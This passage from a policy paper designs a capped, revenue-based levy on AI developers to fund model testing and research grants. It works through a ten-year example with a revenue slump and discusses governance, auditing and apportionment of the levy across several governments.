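rate = (budget + loan repayment + payment into reserve − unspent money) ÷ developers' revenue in the previous year

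Basing the levy on the previous year's revenue gives the fund a year's warning before its income falls. But developers whose sales drop would still pay that year on the previous year's higher sales.

The formula also needs a cap on the rate, set at 0.6% in this example. Without a cap, the rate would double if developers' revenue halved, so they would face the highest rate just after their sales collapsed. A reserve covers the income the fund loses because of the cap. In the example, $150 million a year goes into the reserve until it reaches $450 million.

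Subtracting unspent money prevents a build-up like the one in the Nuclear Waste Fund. If the laboratory hired slowly and left $200 million unspent, developers with $135 billion of revenue would pay 0.45% the next year instead of 0.6%. This gradual reduction is easier to plan around than Superfund's cruder original rule. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Superfund Revenue Act of 1985* (1985), Superfund's excise taxes would stop altogether once they had raised $1.38 billion, or in September 1985 if that came first.

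The fund should keep the $200 million a year for research grants in a separate account. If a court ruled that a regulatory fee on developers could not fund general research, oversight could continue while the legislature found another source for the grants. The fund should also set aside the full cost of a three-year grant from the research account when it makes the award. A drop in revenue would then reduce the number of new grants without closing projects already under way.

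Superfund's experience suggests that a levy should not expire before the work it funds is finished. This levy would run until the fund had repaid its loan, and a review in year eight would give the legislature two years to decide what came next. If the programme continued after year ten with a full reserve, the rate could fall to 0.37%.

### A year in which revenue halves

In this example, developers' taxable revenue is $135 billion a year, except that it falls to $67.5 billion in year six and recovers to $100 billion in year seven. The programme spends $500 million every year and, from year three, repays $155 million of its loan each year. The reserve earns no interest.

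| Year | Taxable revenue | Rate | Levy | Reserve at end of year | Loan at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | $500 million |
| 2 | – | – | – | – | $1,023 million |
| 3 | $135 billion | 0.60% | $805 million | $150 million | $913 million |
| 4 | $135 billion | 0.60% | $805 million | $300 million | $800 million |
| 5 | $135 billion | 0.60% | $805 million | $450 million | $681 million |
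| 6 | $67.5 billion | 0.60% | $405 million | $200 million | $556 million |
| 7 | $100 billion | 0.60% | $600 million | $145 million | $426 million |
| 8 | $135 billion | 0.60% | $805 million | $295 million | $290 million |
| 9 | $135 billion | 0.60% | $805 million | $445 million | $148 million |
| 10 | $135 billion | 0.16% | $210 million | $0 | $0 |

In year six the fund needs $655 million, which would require a levy rate of 0.97%. The cap limits the levy to $405 million, and the reserve provides the other $250 million. Without the reserve, the fund would have only $250 million left after the loan payment and would have to cut the programme in half.

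In year ten the fund spends the rest of the reserve, so developers pay much less. Over the whole period, interest brings their payments to $5.24 billion, $240 million more than the programme costs.

These rules would not be enough in a worse slump. If revenue stayed at $67.5 billion in year seven, the fund would exhaust its reserve and still be $50 million short. If revenue instead halved in year four, before the fund had finished saving, the shortfall would be $100 million. A Treasury credit line on the FDIC's terms could cover either gap. It would not be enough if the fund's income had fallen permanently, because a 0.6% levy on $67.5 billion raises only $405 million, too little for a $500 million programme. The legislature would then have to raise the cap, shrink the programme or add money from general taxes.

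Revenue could also grow, as it did quickly in 2026. At $270 billion, the same $805 million would take a rate of only 0.3%.

### Who decides and who checks

Congress should set the formula, the cap and the yearly spending limit, and leave the tax agency only to calculate the rate. If an official had to judge whether the rate was "adequate", as the energy secretary did, developers could sue over that judgement. If the agency missed a year, the old rate could apply for one more year, and any payments after that could go into escrow.

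Scientists with no shares in AI developers and no recent income from them should approve the grants, with written reviews for every award, to avoid a scandal like the one at Texas's cancer institute. The head of the oversight body would decide which models to test. Developers could comment on the total budget but should have no vote on a grant or a test, because auditors in Gujarat underreported pollution when factories chose and paid them.

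An outside auditor, such as the Government Accountability Office or Britain's National Audit Office, could compare developers' levy returns with their published accounts and check how the money was spent. Accounting errors occur even in established funds. EPA reports that its auditors found errors of about $10.5 million in the revenue it recorded for Superfund in fiscal 2025.

The auditor should also publish an estimate of how much general funding the levy has replaced. Congress often requires states to maintain their own spending when they accept federal grants, but it cannot bind itself to do the same, because its next spending law can override any such commitment. The estimate would at least let developers and researchers see how much funding had been replaced.

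### When several governments send a bill

Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, half of it in the United States and a quarter in the EU. If both governments charged 0.6% of worldwide revenue, the developer would owe $720 million, and some of that money would pay two laboratories to run the same tests. If each government charged 0.6% only on sales to its own customers, the developer would owe $180 million in the United States and $90 million in the EU.

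Charging developers only for local sales prevents governments from taxing the same revenue twice, but it shrinks each government's tax base. If American customers provided half of the $135 billion in the example, a purely American fund would need a rate of up to 1.2% to raise the same money. Two governments could instead split the cost and divide the testing, with one examining biological risks and the other cyber risks. They would have to trust each other with secret test questions and dangerous results, which would be easier for Britain and the United States than for either country and China.

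The Supreme Court held in *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977) that the Constitution requires a state tax on interstate business to be fairly apportioned, among other things. One test is whether, if every state adopted the same tax, a company doing business across state lines would be worse off than one operating in a single state. A state tax of 0.6% on worldwide revenue would almost certainly fail, because fifty such taxes would take 30% of that revenue. A tax on sales within the state would be much safer.

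Fees that recover a state's own costs can add up as well. If all fifty states each opened an office with a budget of $10.4 million, the unconfirmed figure for New York's office, developers would pay $520 million a year, slightly more than the illustrative programme would cost. Most of that would pay for officials in different states to read much the same reports. Congress could let developers subtract state fees from a federal levy, but the federal fund would then lose money whenever another state opened an office. It would be cheaper to have developers file one report with a federal office that shared it with the states, and to limit state fees to work that only the states do.
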